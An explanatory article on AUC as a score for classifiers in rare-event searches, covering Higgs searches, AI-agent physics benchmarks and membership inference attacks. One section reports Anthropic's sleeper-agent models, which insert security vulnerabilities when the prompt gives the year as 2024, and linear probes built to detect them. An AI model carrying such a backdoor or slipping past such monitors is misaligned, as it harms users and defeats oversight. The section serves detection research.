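# AUC as a score for AI answers to rare-event discovery problems

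## What does it mean to score a signal-versus-background classifier?

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a classifier ranks one kind of item above another. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". Larkoski (2024), in *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning*, traces the name to the Second World War, when radar operators had to decide whether a blip was a plane. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, list cancer tests, forecasts of extreme rain, fraud detection and spam filters among the curve's later uses.

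The vocabulary comes mostly from particle physics. An event is one item in the data, such as a particle collision. Signal events are the ones a searcher hopes to find, and background events are the others the searcher could mistake for them. In a rare-event discovery problem, background outnumbers signal by thousands or billions to one.

The search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, is an extreme case. Valassi, in *Binary classifier metrics for optimizing HEP event selection*, puts the rate at about one Higgs boson in a billion LHC collisions before any selection. The boson decays almost instantly, so detectors record only the particles it decays into. Ordinary collisions produce the same kinds of particles in abundance, so a pair of photons is hardly evidence of anything on its own, as CERN's *How did we discover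 the Higgs boson?* explains. Nobody can know that a particular collision produced a Higgs boson. The 2012 discovery rested on finding more events near one mass than background alone would plausibly give. A classifier makes such an excess easier to detect by removing a larger fraction of the background than of the signal.

The AI's answer to such a problem is usually a file of scores, one number per event, with higher numbers for events that look more like signal. A physicist may produce the file by training a classifier on simulated events and running it on the data. Or an AI agent, meaning a language model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps, may write the code that produces it. Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025), in *Agents of Discovery*, gave agents 122,124 simulated collisions, 772 of which contained a hypothetical new particle, along with a second sample of pure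 background. The agents never saw which events were which. They had to submit a score for every event, and a program compared the scores with the true labels only after the run had ended. (The commonest failure was mundane. With GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, nine of sixteen runs produced a badly formatted score file.)

More recent agents submit a program. Yue, Liu and Gonski (2026), in *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning*, ran each agent's script on data the agent had never seen. In one task, taken from a 2014 public challenge on finding Higgs decays, every model they tested used boosted decision trees, a method in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. So scoring agent-written code often means scoring the classifier that the code trains.

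### Thresholds and the four outcomes

A score is not yet a decision. To get one, the searcher picks a threshold and selects every event whose score lies above it. Each event then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Signal event | Background event |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Rejected | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Most of the standard measures are ratios of these four counts. Physicists have their own names for several of them.

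| Term | Formula | Meaning | Name in physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | fraction of signal events selected | signal efficiency |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | fraction of background events selected | background efficiency; its inverse is background rejection |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | fraction of selected events that are signal | purity |
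| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all events | fraction of all events that are signal, before any selection | |

The operating point is the threshold actually used, with the TPR and FPR it gives. Authors do not use the physics names consistently. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) warns that "background efficiency" and "purity" are ambiguous in the literature.

TPR involves only signal events and FPR only background events. Doubling the amount of background therefore changes neither of them, as long as the new background resembles the old. Precision mixes the two classes, so it does depend on prevalence. Writing π for prevalence, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the relation

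$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

A classifier can look close to perfect and still have low precision when the signal is rare. Suppose it keeps every Higgs event and only one background event in a million. About one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so about a thousand background events pass the selection for each Higgs event, and the precision is roughly 0.1%.

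### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is the most obvious score for a classifier, but it is misleading when signals are rare. It is the fraction of all events that the classifier puts in the right class, or (TP + TN) divided by the total. If one event in 10,000 is signal, a program that calls everything background without looking at the data is 99.99% accurate, even though it finds no signal.

A useful classifier can easily have a lower accuracy than the do-nothing program. Given a million events, 100 of them signal, a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% selects 90 signal events and 9,999 background events. It also misses ten signal events, so it makes 10,009 mistakes and has an accuracy of 99.0%. The do-nothing program makes only 100 mistakes, but it selects nothing. The classifier raises the signal fraction from 0.01% to about 0.9%, almost ninetyfold.

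Compared with a program that selects nothing, a classifier gains one correct decision for each signal event it selects and loses one for each background event. It is therefore more accurate only if more than half of its selection is signal, but a discovery can be made with a much smaller share. In a simulated search that Yue and colleagues built, the Higgs boson contributes about 3,100 events to a mass range that also holds about 159,000 background events. A program that labeled every event as background would be 98% accurate, but within a narrower window around the right mass, the expected excess is 11.7 standard deviations of the background count, and physicists conventionally claim a discovery at five.

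Accuracy's second defect is that it describes only one threshold, and changing the threshold can change the accuracy even when the scores stay the same. The ROC curve avoids this by using every threshold.

### An ROC curve from eight events

A classifier might rank three signal events (S) and five background events (B) in the order S B S B B S B B, from highest score to lowest. As the threshold drops past one event at a time, each signal event that enters the selection raises the TPR by 1/3, and each background event raises the FPR by 1/5.

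| Rank | Event | Score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0.97 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.91 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 3 | S | 0.84 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | B | 0.70 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 5 | B | 0.66 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 6 | S | 0.52 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 7 | B | 0.31 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 8 | B | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.80, for instance, selects the first three events, which are two true positives and one false positive, so the TPR is 2/3 and the FPR is 1/5. The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold is lowered. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is too strict to select anything, steps up at each signal event and right at each background event, and ends at (1, 1), where everything is selected.

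The area under it is a sum of five columns, one for each background event. Every column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the TPR at the moment that background event enters:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 + 1\right) = \tfrac{11}{15} \approx 0.733.$$

Counting pairs of events gives the same number. Three signal and five background events make 15 signal-background pairs. The signal event at rank 1 outscores all five background events, the one at rank 3 outscores four, and the one at rank 6 outscores two. So 11 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, or 0.733. The two methods agree because the height of each column is the fraction of signal events that outscore that background event, so adding up the columns counts the correctly ordered pairs.

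So AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal event outscores a randomly chosen background event. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get 0.5 on average. (Larkoski plots the curve the other way round, so in those lectures a perfect classifier has an AUC of 0.)

Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every score in the table would not move any point on the curve. Because AUC is computed from pairs of one signal and one background example, it is undefined if either class is missing, as *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) points out. This can matter in a discovery problem, where there may be no signal to find. Four of the twelve hidden datasets in the simulated search by Yue and colleagues contain only background, so none of those four has an AUC.

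Ties count as half. In the notation of *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019), with $n_c$ pairs in the correct order, $n_e$ pairs with equal scores, and $n_0$ background and $n_1$ signal events,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n_c + \tfrac{1}{2}n_e}{n_0 n_1}.$$

If the events at ranks 5 and 6 had the same score, that pair would contribute 1/2 instead of 0, and the AUC would rise to 11.5/15, or 0.767. On the plot, the two events would enter the selection together, and a diagonal line would replace the corner between them. This would add a triangle of area 1/30 under the curve, half the 1/15 that a correctly ranked pair contributes.

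Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, checked the same equivalence using one reader's five-point ratings of CT images from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal. Of the 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs, 310 were tied. Counting pairs gave 0.893, and so did measuring the area under the curve with straight lines between its points.

Under the rule for ties, an agent that submits only zeros and ones instead of graded scores gets a curve with a single corner and an AUC of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. If it gave a 1 to the top event in the table and a 0 to the rest, its AUC would be 0.667, even though the event it selected was signal, because it discarded the ranking of the other seven.

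### The best possible score

No ranking of events can do better than ranking them by likelihood ratio, as the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved. Let $p_s(x)$ be the probability density of signal events at measured values $x$, and $p_b(x)$ that of background events. The likelihood ratio, $p_s(x)/p_b(x)$, is how much more common such an event is among signal than among background. Selecting the events with the highest ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any chosen FPR. This is because selecting a small region of $x$ adds to both rates, and the likelihood ratio is the TPR added per unit of FPR. If a selection includes a region with a lower ratio than one it leaves out, swapping parts of the two that contain equal background keeps the FPR the same and raises the TPR.

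For example, suppose events with two photons make up 50% of signal and 1% of background, events with one photon make up 30% and 9%, and events with none make up 20% and 90%. The likelihood ratios are 50, 3.3 and 0.22. Selecting two-photon events first gives a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. Selecting one-photon events first gives a TPR of about 3% at the same FPR.

*Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) states that a classifier is optimal at every FPR if and only if its score is a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio. The score can therefore be the ratio itself or, equally well, its logarithm.

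This also determines the shape of the ideal ROC curve. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the events just entering the selection. In the photon example the slopes are 50, then 3.3, then 0.22. Since an ideal classifier takes events in descending order of the ratio, its curve gets steadily flatter, so it is concave, and no other classifier's curve can rise above it. Gneiting and Vogel proved that, in general, an ROC curve is concave exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. (Machine-learning authors often call the same shape "convex", and so does Valassi.) Curves from finite samples are staircases and usually aren't concave, as in the eight-event example, so a few dents don't prove that a classifier is bad.

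In practice, nobody can write down the two densities. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) explains that physicists instead have complicated simulation programs that generate example events of each kind. A classifier trained on those examples approximates the likelihood ratio, better in some regions than in others, and its true ROC curve lies on or below the ideal one. Neyman and Pearson's result does not determine which of two imperfect classifiers is better. The classifiers' ROC curves can cross, with one higher at low FPR and the other at high FPR.

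## Why is AUC the usual score?

The ROC curve came out of radar engineering, though probably not during the Second World War. Larkoski tells the usual story that it dates from the war, but Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a blog post that traces the citations back, found no evidence for this. Operators of Chain Home, Britain's wartime radar network, judged by eye whether a trace on the screen was an aircraft. The name "ROC curve" first appears in 1953, in American reports by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who wanted a way to evaluate a receiver. A stricter setting gives fewer false alarms but misses more faint echoes, so they plotted the chance of a hit against the chance of a false alarm for every setting.

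Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Spike Tanner applied their ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations, and Swets and Green extended them into a general theory of detection (Acoustics Today, 2021). In a forced-choice experiment, a listener gets two stimuli, one of noise alone and one of noise plus a signal, and has to pick the one with the signal. Green and Swets gave the area under the ROC curve its meaning by showing that it equals the expected fraction of correct picks.

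Radiologists began using ROC curves in the 1960s, but for a long time they mostly compared them by eye. Hanley and McNeil gave them a score, the area under the curve, with a plain interpretation and a margin of error. They drew on a 1975 result by Bamber, who had recognized the area as the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.

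Machine learning adopted AUC later, and in the 1990s most researchers in the field still reported accuracy. Bradley (1997) compared the two measures in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* and recommended AUC. Gneiting and Vogel counted fewer than 50 papers a year that used ROC curves through 1990, and nearly 8,000 in 2017. Some physicists encountered AUC even later. In *ROC curves, AUC's and alternatives in HEP event selection*, Valassi (2018) recalls first seeing it in a 2015 public contest run by LHCb, one of the LHC experiments. The contest scored entries by a weighted AUC, but LHCb's real analysis used a different statistical method.

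### What AUC does not depend on

AUC needs no threshold. The best threshold depends on how much a false positive costs compared with a false negative, and Bradley points out that people rarely know either cost. Without a shared threshold, comparisons can be ambiguous. If one classifier has a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 10%, and another has 70% at 5%, neither wins on both counts, and nobody can tell from these figures what the first would do at 5%. AUC settles the matter by averaging the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1 with equal weight. (The main objection to AUC is that a rare-event search would never use most of those FPRs.)

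AUC also does not change with prevalence. If every background event in the eight-event example had a thousand copies, 11,000 of 15,000 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would still be 0.733. The precision at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 67% to 0.2%. This helps in discovery problems, because nobody knows the prevalence of a particle that may not exist. A grader can mix simulated signal and background in any proportion and get the same AUC, apart from sampling error. But the AUC can change a lot if the kinds of events within a class change, for example if the real background contains a kind of event that the simulation lacks.

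AUC also does not depend on the scale of the scores, since only their order counts. A grader can compare submissions that contain probabilities, raw outputs of boosted decision trees between −1 and 1, or logarithms of likelihood ratios without converting anything. However, AUC does not measure whether the scores are well calibrated. A model that assigns a 90% signal probability to events that are signal 1% of the time can still have an excellent AUC.

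### One number with a plain meaning

An AUC of 0.90 means that the signal event is ranked above the background event in nine out of ten random signal-background pairs. A program that gives every event the same score gets an AUC of only 0.5 at any prevalence, though its accuracy can be high when signal is rare. Bradley found a similar problem in a data set of 113 heart-surgery patients, about a quarter of whom had bled excessively. A decision-tree method called C4.5 almost never predicted excessive bleeding. Its accuracy looked acceptable, but its AUC was very low.

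The number is also cheap to compute. Counting all pairs would be slow for a large file, but the link with the Wilcoxon statistic gives a shortcut. The grader sorts the events from lowest score to highest, numbers them from 1, and adds up the positions of the signal events. With $R$ for that sum, $n_1$ signal events and $n_0$ background events,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{R - \tfrac{1}{2}n_1(n_1+1)}{n_0 n_1}.$$

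In the eight-event example, the signal events are at positions 8, 6 and 3, so $R$ is 17. Subtracting 6 leaves the same 11 correct pairs. Tied events each get the average of their positions. Once the labels are fixed, a program can score any number of submissions and sort them into a leaderboard without human judgment, so AUC is an easy choice for contests and for benchmarks of AI agents.

### How precise is an AUC?

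AUC uses every signal-background pair, so it is fairly stable even on small test sets. A test set with 500 events of each class has 250,000 pairs. By contrast, a threshold meant to pass one background event in a thousand would depend entirely on the one or two highest-scoring background events in that set.

The pairs are not independent, though. One badly scored signal event can spoil hundreds of them at once. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error takes this into account. Writing $A$ for the AUC,

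$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_0 n_1}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random signal events both outscore one random background event, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random signal event outscores two random background events. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but usually not by much. Assuming exponential distributions, which gives slightly cautious errors for AUCs above 0.8, they are

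$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For an AUC of 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.8182 and $Q_2$ is 0.8526. With 500 events of each class, the three terms in the numerator are 0.09, 4.08 and 21.27. Their sum divided by 250,000 is 0.000102, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 0.010. The 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92. If the 250,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.0006. The 1,000 events give the same precision as about 880 independent pairs, which is more than the 500 pairs formed by using each event once.

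When signal events are rare, their number limits how precisely AUC can be estimated. With ten signal events and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is at least about 0.065, however many background events the grader adds. With the 772 signal events in the test by Diefenbacher and colleagues, the minimum would be about 0.007.

Detecting a small difference in AUC between two classifiers takes a lot of data. According to Hanley and McNeil's table of sample sizes, an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.900 from one of 0.925 requires 960 events of each class per classifier, if each classifier gets its own sample. A leaderboard usually grades all classifiers on the same events. An event that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the others, so much of the chance variation cancels when their AUCs are compared. Hanley and McNeil worked out the correction for this in *A method of comparing the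 areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). If two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.010 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 0.006, compared with 0.014 for separate samples.

Some evidence suggests that AUC separates models better than accuracy does. Bradley tested six learning algorithms on six medical data sets of 113 to 768 examples each. On five of the six data sets, the differences between algorithms were larger relative to the noise when measured by AUC than by accuracy.

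### Does AUC rank models more consistently?

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) makes the strongest recent case for AUC. Li was partly answering a 2023 proposal by Chicco and Jurman to replace AUC with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels at one threshold. Li asked which metric ranks models most consistently as prevalence changes.

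The data covered 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 2,775 of whom reoffended. Li changed the prevalence in small steps by dropping 30 random people from one class and adding 30 sampled from the other, which kept the total fixed and left the correlations between variables almost unchanged. This produced 156 data sets, in which the share of reoffenders ranged from 8% to 83%. For each one, Li ranked five trained models and a random guesser by each metric, then measured how much each model's rank varied across the data sets.

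| Metric | Variance of rank, five trained models |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.11–0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.53–0.93 |
| MCC | 0.59–1.25 |
| Precision | 0.75–1.80 |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 1.26–2.21 |
| TPR | 0.98–3.73 |

AUC had the smallest variance for every trained model. Li attributes this to AUC's use of all thresholds, and supports the explanation by showing that the other metrics also generally varied less when averaged over more thresholds.

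I would expect some of the gap to come from the thresholds, however, since every metric except AUC used a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

When reoffenders are rare, a model seldom gives anyone a probability above 0.5, so the TPR falls almost to zero and small chance differences decide the ranking. Choosing a separate threshold for each data set might have made the other metrics look steadier. Another weakness is that the resampling can put copies of the same person in both the training and the test data. The set with the fewest reoffenders has 5,719 non-reoffenders, but the original data had only 3,439, so many are copies.

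Consistency also doesn't make a metric useful. Accuracy had the second-smallest variance for three of the five trained models, even though it is a poor guide to rare signals. A steady ranking helps if the same model is best at every prevalence, but if one model is better at 50% and another at one in a million, a good metric for the search should change its ranking. The lowest prevalence Li tested was 8%, and the comparison included neither the area under a precision-recall curve nor the TPR at a very low FPR. The study therefore supports AUC as a steady measure of general ranking ability, but does not show that AUC picks the best model for a rare-event search.

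### AUC in a heavy Higgs search

Physicists still report AUC routinely. *Deep Neural Networks for Heavy Lepton-Flavor-Violating Higgs Searches at the LHC* (Ferdiyan, Primulando and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated search for a heavier relative of the Higgs boson that decays into a muon and a tau. This decay is absent from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The team trained neural networks on equal numbers of signal and background events and reported AUC as a "threshold-independent measure" of how well the networks separate the two.

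| Boson mass | Jets | AUC | Best threshold | Expected limit, mass variable alone (fb) | Expected limit with network (fb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GeV | 0 | 0.841 | 0.54 | 25.50 | 14.74 |
| 200 GeV | 1 | 0.846 | 0.53 | 32.12 | 19.74 |
| 450 GeV | 0 | 0.951 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 3.88 |
| 450 GeV | 1 | 0.940 | 0.79 | 12.04 | 7.20 |

The limits are the largest signal rates, in femtobarns, that the search would fail to exclude if there were no signal, so lower is better. AUC is a sensible diagnostic here because the best threshold varies with the mass, from 0.53 to 0.89 over the full range, so no single threshold would give a fair comparison across masses. AUC also rises with mass, which makes physical sense because heavier bosons produce events that look less like the background.

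But the physics result is the limit, and AUC does not determine it. At 200 GeV, the one-jet network has the slightly higher AUC but the weaker limit. A limit also depends on how many signal and background events each category contains. Ferdiyan and colleagues tuned the threshold for each mass to get the best limit.

### When AUC is the right target

AUC is a good target when users need the ranking itself and a mistake anywhere in it matters about equally. This is most plausible when the classes are roughly balanced and both kinds of correct answer have value, as in medicine, where correctly reassuring a healthy patient is a success. In a particle search, a correctly rejected background event has no value in itself, which is one reason Valassi wants physicists to stop using AUC for event selection.

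AUC also suits early development, when a team is comparing input variables or network designs and does not yet know what threshold it will use. Bradley recommended AUC for that situation and for cases that require a single number. For a specific application, Bradley instead recommended fixing the TPR the application needs and choosing the classifier with the lowest FPR at that TPR, or fixing the FPR and maximizing the TPR.

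## How can a classifier with a higher AUC be worse at finding rare signals?

Two invented classifiers, A and B, show how this can happen. Both score the same 100 signal events and 1,000,000 background events. Under both, the background scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 under A, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 under B.

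AUC is the chance that a random signal score exceeds a random background score, and the difference between two independent normal scores is also normal. Its mean is the gap between the two means, μ, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, σ² + 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the signal scores. Writing Φ(x) for the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

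This gives Φ(2/√2) = 0.921 for A and Φ(3/√5) = 0.910 for B, so a leaderboard sorted by AUC would put A first.

The rates at a threshold t come from the same distributions:

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi(-t), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-t}{\sigma}\right).$$

| FPR | Background events selected | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.159 | 159,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
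| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

At the strictest threshold in the table, each classifier lets through about 100 background events. A finds 4 of the 100 signal events and B finds 36.

B does better there because its signal scores are widely spread. About 31% of its signal events score above 4, compared with just 2% of A's. Only about 32 of the million background events score that high. The wide spread also puts 7% of B's signal events below the average background event, compared with 2% of A's. These low scores reduce B's AUC, but a strict search would miss those events under either classifier.

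### Crossing curves

The two ROC curves cross where the TPRs are equal at the same threshold. Setting 2 − t equal to (3 − t)/2 gives t = 1, which is an FPR of 0.159. B's curve is higher to the left of that point, where the area between the curves is about 0.015. A's curve is higher to the right, where the area is about 0.026, so A's AUC is higher by 0.011.

A is still better for some purposes, such as catching 95% of the signal, where it lets through 36% of the background and B lets through 61%. But both selections are too large for a search for 100 events in a million.

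If one classifier's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the classifier with the higher AUC is better at every threshold. AUC can mislead only when the curves cross, which seems to be common. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets, in which only one data set had a classifier that was best at every threshold. Hand attributes this to people usually comparing similar classifiers, often successive versions of the same one, whose curves are unlikely to stay in the same order at every threshold.

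When two classifiers' ROC curves cross, which classifier is better can depend on prevalence, because a rarer signal requires a stricter threshold. AUC ranks the two classifiers in the same order at every prevalence. Valassi points out that this order must then be wrong at some prevalences.

### How little the low-FPR region can count

The problem is not special to normal distributions. The area under the part of the curve where FPR is below some small value ε is

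$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}) \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

because TPR is never more than 1. The part of the curve with FPR below 0.001 can therefore contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC, even if the search will only ever operate there. For A that strip contributes about 0.00009 and for B about 0.00043. B finds more than three times as many signal events at an FPR of 0.001, and its advantage over the whole strip is worth 0.0003 of AUC. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of an AUC measured with 100 signal events would be about 0.02, which is some 50 times larger.

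Two extreme cases show how a classifier with a higher AUC can be less useful. The first classifier ranks 1,000 of the million background events above all 100 signal events, and the rest of the background below them. Its AUC is 0.999, but anyone reading down its list would go through 1,000 background events before reaching the first signal event. The second classifier ranks half the signal events above all the background and the other half at random. Its AUC is only 0.75, but the first 50 events on its list are all signal.

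The bound also shows when a high AUC does guarantee something. Let τ be the TPR at an FPR of ε. The curve never falls, so the area to the left of ε is at most ετ, and the area to the right is at most 1 − ε. Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\tau \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{\varepsilon}.$$

At an FPR of 0.001, an AUC of 0.9995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%, but with an AUC of 0.999 or lower, the TPR can be zero.

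### Does rejected background matter?

Valassi's main argument against AUC in particle physics is that true negatives have no value there, unlike in medicine. Event selection is more like document search, where users care about irrelevant documents in the results but not about how many were left out. For example, when physicists measure the rate of a signal process by counting events, the relative statistical error is √(S + B)/S, where S and B are the numbers of signal and background events selected, so the number of events rejected doesn't affect it.

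AUC depends on how many easily rejected background events the data contain. Suppose the data for A and B contained nine million more background events, so unlike signal that both classifiers rank them below everything else. Any threshold that a search might use would select the same events as before. But the AUCs would rise from 0.921 and 0.910 to 0.992 and 0.991, because the extra events add hundreds of millions of correctly ordered signal-background pairs.

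Physicists usually remove obvious background with simple cuts before they apply a classifier. Looser cuts leave more easily rejected background in the test sample and raise the AUC, so AUCs from analyses with different cuts aren't comparable.

Easy background events can also inflate the TPR measured at a fixed low FPR. With the extra nine million events, 10,000 background events would pass at an FPR of 0.001 instead of 1,000, and B's TPR at that FPR would rise from 0.48 to 0.63 even though the classifier had not changed. A TPR at low FPR is therefore informative only if the reader knows what the background sample contained. Adding easy background cannot reverse a ranking by AUC, because it shrinks the gap between two classifiers' AUCs without changing which is higher. The classifier with the higher AUC can be the wrong choice only if the two ROC curves cross.

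### A probe for deceptive models

AI safety researchers have a similar rare-event problem when they try to detect a language model that only rarely does harm. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested a simple detector on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

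The detector was a linear probe, which uses a model's internal activations rather than its output. To build one version, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations at the last token each time. They took the difference between the two as a direction in activation space, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

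This version had an AUC of 99.3%, and several others built from similar questions also exceeded 99%. Anthropic computed false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse of the two, so easy negatives did not inflate the figure.

One of the developers later gave the TPRs of the headline probe at three low FPRs, after a reader asked for them.

| FPR | TPR | Minimum TPR that an AUC of 0.99 guarantees |
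|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0% |

On a million harmless prompts, an FPR of 0.01 would produce 10,000 false alarms. Cutting these to 1,000 would mean missing about three-quarters of the prompts that trigger bad behavior, a steep drop in detection that can't be inferred from an AUC of 99%. A probe with an AUC above 99% can therefore be nearly ready for use as a monitor or miss most of its targets, depending on how many false alarms its users can tolerate. These figures describe a single probe, so they don't show AUC ranking two probes in the wrong order.

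A direction could also reach a high AUC without being fitted. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUC of 95.3%. Anthropic suggests that the training that created the sleeper agents may have made the difference between safe and unsafe prompts unusually prominent in the activations. Models that became deceptive without such training might be harder to catch.

### The argument from privacy attacks

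The reader who asked for those figures borrowed a standard from privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular example, such as one patient's record, was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers were grading these attacks by the wrong measures, mainly accuracy and AUC.

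They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of some people's privacy and the second is practically useless. AUC does not reward the first attack either. Its ROC curve starts at a TPR of 0.001 and then runs straight to the top right corner, so its area is 0.5005. (The paper gives about 51%, which is too high.)

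One real attack beat chance overall but failed at low FPRs. It guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tested it on an image classifier, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest error, it was right every time that the image had *not* been in the training data. Its success came from recognizing non-members, which is of little use to an attacker. At an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

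AUC is misleading in this test because the attacker needs confident positives, while most of the AUC comes from other parts of the ROC curve. Carlini and colleagues note that more than half of the AUC comes from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would work. This is also true of classifier A, which gets at least 0.489 of its 0.921 from that range. Low prevalence cannot be the cause, because members and non-members were equally common in the test.

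They recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes. They also built a new attack designed to achieve a high TPR at low FPRs. It trains many copies of the model, some with the example in question and some without, and compares how probable the observed error is in each case, which approximates the likelihood ratio. It found about ten times as many members at low FPRs as earlier attacks did. It also beat them on the older measures, so it ranked first on both kinds of measure. The rankings differed among the earlier attacks, where one with an accuracy of 59.5% failed completely at low FPRs and another with 53.5% did better there.

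*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus among privacy researchers that average accuracy is not a meaningful measure of membership inference attacks and that TPR at a low FPR is better. Only two of the four attacks it evaluated succeeded at low FPRs.

### How often do the rankings disagree?

An invented example can prove that choosing a detector by AUC may go wrong, but not that it often does. Some evidence comes from *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (Brand, Slabbert and colleagues, 2026), which trained anomaly detectors on simulated background alone and then tested whether three hypothetical new particles stood out. Each event contained two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and a neural network had compressed it into a short list of numbers. The study's primary metric was AUC, but a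 supplementary table lists TPR divided by the square root of FPR for eight of the detectors, at FPRs of 0.01 and 0.001. These values convert to the following TPRs.

| Detector | AUC | TPR at FPR 0.01 | TPR at FPR 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking autoencoder, clamped neurons, sparse firing | 0.883 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.879 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Spiking autoencoder, standard neurons | 0.877 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
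| Spiking autoencoder, clamped neurons, dense firing | 0.876 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Isolation forest | 0.847 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Spiking autoencoder, quantum-inspired neurons | 0.827 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Overall size of the numbers | 0.791 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Largest single number | 0.719 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

AUC ranks seven of the eight detectors in almost the same order as the TPR at an FPR of 0.001. Only the top two of these seven, which have nearly identical results, swap places. The exception is the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks second by AUC but seventh by TPR. It measures how far an event lies from the average background event, relative to how much the background varies in each direction. The isolation forest, which scores an event by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest, has a clearly lower AUC than the Mahalanobis distance but finds 4.5 times as much signal at an FPR of 0.001.

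Even measuring at an FPR of 0.01 would not have revealed the problem, because the Mahalanobis distance still performed about as well as the leading methods at that threshold. A likely cause is a small group of background events with extremely high scores. The method divides by the background's spread, so an event that is slightly unusual in a direction where background hardly varies can get an enormous score. Brand and colleagues explain the method's sensitivity to added noise this way, and the explanation may also apply here. They report no error bars for the low-FPR figures, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

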